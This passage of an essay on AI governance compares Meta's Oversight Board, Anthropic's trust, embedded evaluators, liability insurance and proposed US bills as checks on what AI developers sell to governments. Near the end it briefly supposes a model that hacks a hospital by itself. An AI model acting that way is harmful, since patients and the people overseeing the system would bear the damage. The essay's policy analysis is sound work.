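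Suzanne Nossel, another member of the board, wrote in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that the 80-page document setting out how Anthropic hopes Claude will behave is "about vibes, not rights". In *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), she drew on her experience of the board to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. The title alludes to Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens and so told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. The comparison suits a developer that sets up a committee before a tempting buyer appears, provided the developer cannot later disband it.

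In October the Oversight Board addressed AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The board's members have a stake in the model they recommend. As of July, no other company had publicly shown interest in working with the board, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

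The Oversight Board's record is respectable within a narrow field. Yoshino and Lemos count more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, which includes partial adoption, Meta has adopted about three quarters of the recommendations. The board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* complained that a few had remained under "feasibility assessment" for more than two years. The board's work has also widened slowly. It had existed for about five years before it agreed to review how Meta disables accounts. Louise Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, described this review as a first. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* argues that the board has consistently avoided the hardest and most controversial questions, which it was created to address.

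Meta can obey most of its Oversight Board's rulings cheaply, by restoring or deleting a post, without losing a customer or sending revenue to a rival. A company would find it much harder to keep a promise to obey a committee that blocked a large military contract. But the committee's job would be easier in one respect, because a developer probably signs few enough military contracts for it to read them all, while the board sees a tiny sample of the billions of items people post on Meta's platforms every day.

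### Anthropic's trust and the panel on AGI

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has power over the company's directors but not its contracts, and its trustees do not review sales. By July 2026 its appointees held a majority of the board, so they could in principle dismiss a chief executive who signed a deal they opposed. But Yoshino and Lemos point out that the trustees serve only one-year terms, that shareholders can override them in ways few people understand, and that the trust's governing agreement is not public.

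Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public would further limit the trust's power. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the trust would keep electing most of the directors, while a company owned by the co-founders would have 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. If somebody offered to buy Anthropic, the founders would therefore probably have more say than the trustees in the shareholders' vote. The trust's power has no end date, but an amendment can change it.

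OpenAI and Microsoft announced a panel with a narrower role in October 2025. Its independent experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI, on which some of Microsoft's commercial rights depended. A similar panel could have determined when DeepMind's Ethics Board gained its reported power over AGI. But the OpenAI panel's question was technical. It had no role in reviewing sales and could have verified AGI without considering who would use it or for what. Because the panel was created by contract, the two companies could also agree to abolish it, so the clause is more useful as a drafting model than as a way to make a committee permanent.

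### Verifiers whom the developers choose

Some critics think private arrangements are the wrong tool, however well drafted. Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, objects that the safeguards in the Pentagon's contracts exist because two chief executives negotiated separately, with no common framework or independent verification, which he calls "improvisation." According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), neither OpenAI's agreement nor Anthropic's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners. An ethics committee with foreign members would probably have noticed that omission, but it could have protected foreigners only from its own company's model.

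One alternative is the independent verification organisation, a private body that a government would license to check AI developers against safety outcomes. Supporters argue that legislators understand these systems less well than the developers do, and that competing verifiers could keep their standards up to date. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that by 2026 Connecticut had enacted a pilot under which the state may approve up to five such organisations. Their certificates would help a developer in court without fully protecting it from liability. Virginia had ordered a study, and a Californian bill that offered developers a shield from liability had failed.

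The article's main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay whoever certifies them. Suppose Connecticut approves five organisations and one of them refuses to certify a model. The developer can take its business to another the following year, and all five know this, which puts pressure on them to certify. A regulator could remove much of this pressure by assigning verifiers at random and collecting the fees itself. An ethics committee has the same weakness if the seller chooses and pays its members.

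A similar dispute arose in autumn 2026 over embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compared four open letters from that year and found that all of them treated independent oversight as essential, although relatively few people had signed more than one. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) said that developers should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them or make their payment depend on the findings. Those conditions still allow a developer to pay evaluators a flat fee, and the evaluators might hope to be hired again the next year.

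Altman had promised evaluators at OpenAI the same access as employees. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers said the programme fell far short of that promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short but thought the four organisations were credible, and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), Aswad, a co-chair of the Oversight Board, asked whether Anthropic's version would create meaningful oversight.

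The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. Bak-Coleman (2026) writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of these organisations share funders and board members and have close ties to industry. The head of one, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such experience can be useful, and it does not show that anyone's findings are wrong. But most outsiders who understand a developer's systems have worked with developers, so an ethics committee that wanted technical members would also struggle to find independent ones.

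### Insurance

AI Frontiers favors requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the claims out of its own capital, so it has a reason to examine the developer carefully and charge more for careless practices. Having an ethics committee could also lower a developer's premium.

In the earlier example, Calder's binding committee cut the chance of serious misuse from 10% to 4% for a buyer that accepted it. If each case of misuse would cost the insurer $50 million, the expected cost falls from $5 million to $2 million. Calder could then save up to $3 million on its premium, probably more than enough to pay the committee. But if only one case in ten leads to a successful claim, because the victims never learn what happened or the ministry's conduct was lawful, the maximum saving falls to $300,000. Insurance therefore gives a seller the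 least incentive to prevent secret or lawful abuses, which are the main reason it needs an ethics committee.

### Laws on the developer and laws on the buyer

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AI Frontiers' objection applies to these audits too, because the developers commission them.

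In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have made the largest developers hire licensed verification organisations; the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. That liability would cover a model that hacks a hospital by itself, but probably not a border ministry's deliberate use of face recognition on demonstrators, because the software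 would be doing what its user intended.

Verification organisations, compliance audits and these three proposals deal mainly with the developer and the safety of its system. The embedded evaluators would pay a little more attention to how the system is used, since the AI Evaluator Forum wants them to investigate significant incidents of real-world harm. An insurer has some reason to ask about customers whose conduct could lead to a claim. But none of them would decide whether a particular ministry should have the system, so Calder's software could pass every check and still go to the police unit that watches demonstrations.

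Under export licensing, a government reviews the buyer and the intended use, but only for sales abroad, and it has diplomatic and commercial interests of its own. Israel's licensing of NSO's exports did not prevent abuses by NSO's customers.

When a government buys from a domestic company, the closest legal equivalent of a use restriction is a statute that binds the government itself. Congress could forbid agencies from building profiles of Americans with location data they have bought, which would cover part of what Anthropic tried to prohibit by contract. The bill would need enough votes to pass, and secret programmes would still be hard to detect. But the prohibition would come from elected legislators, and the Pentagon could not escape it by changing suppliers.
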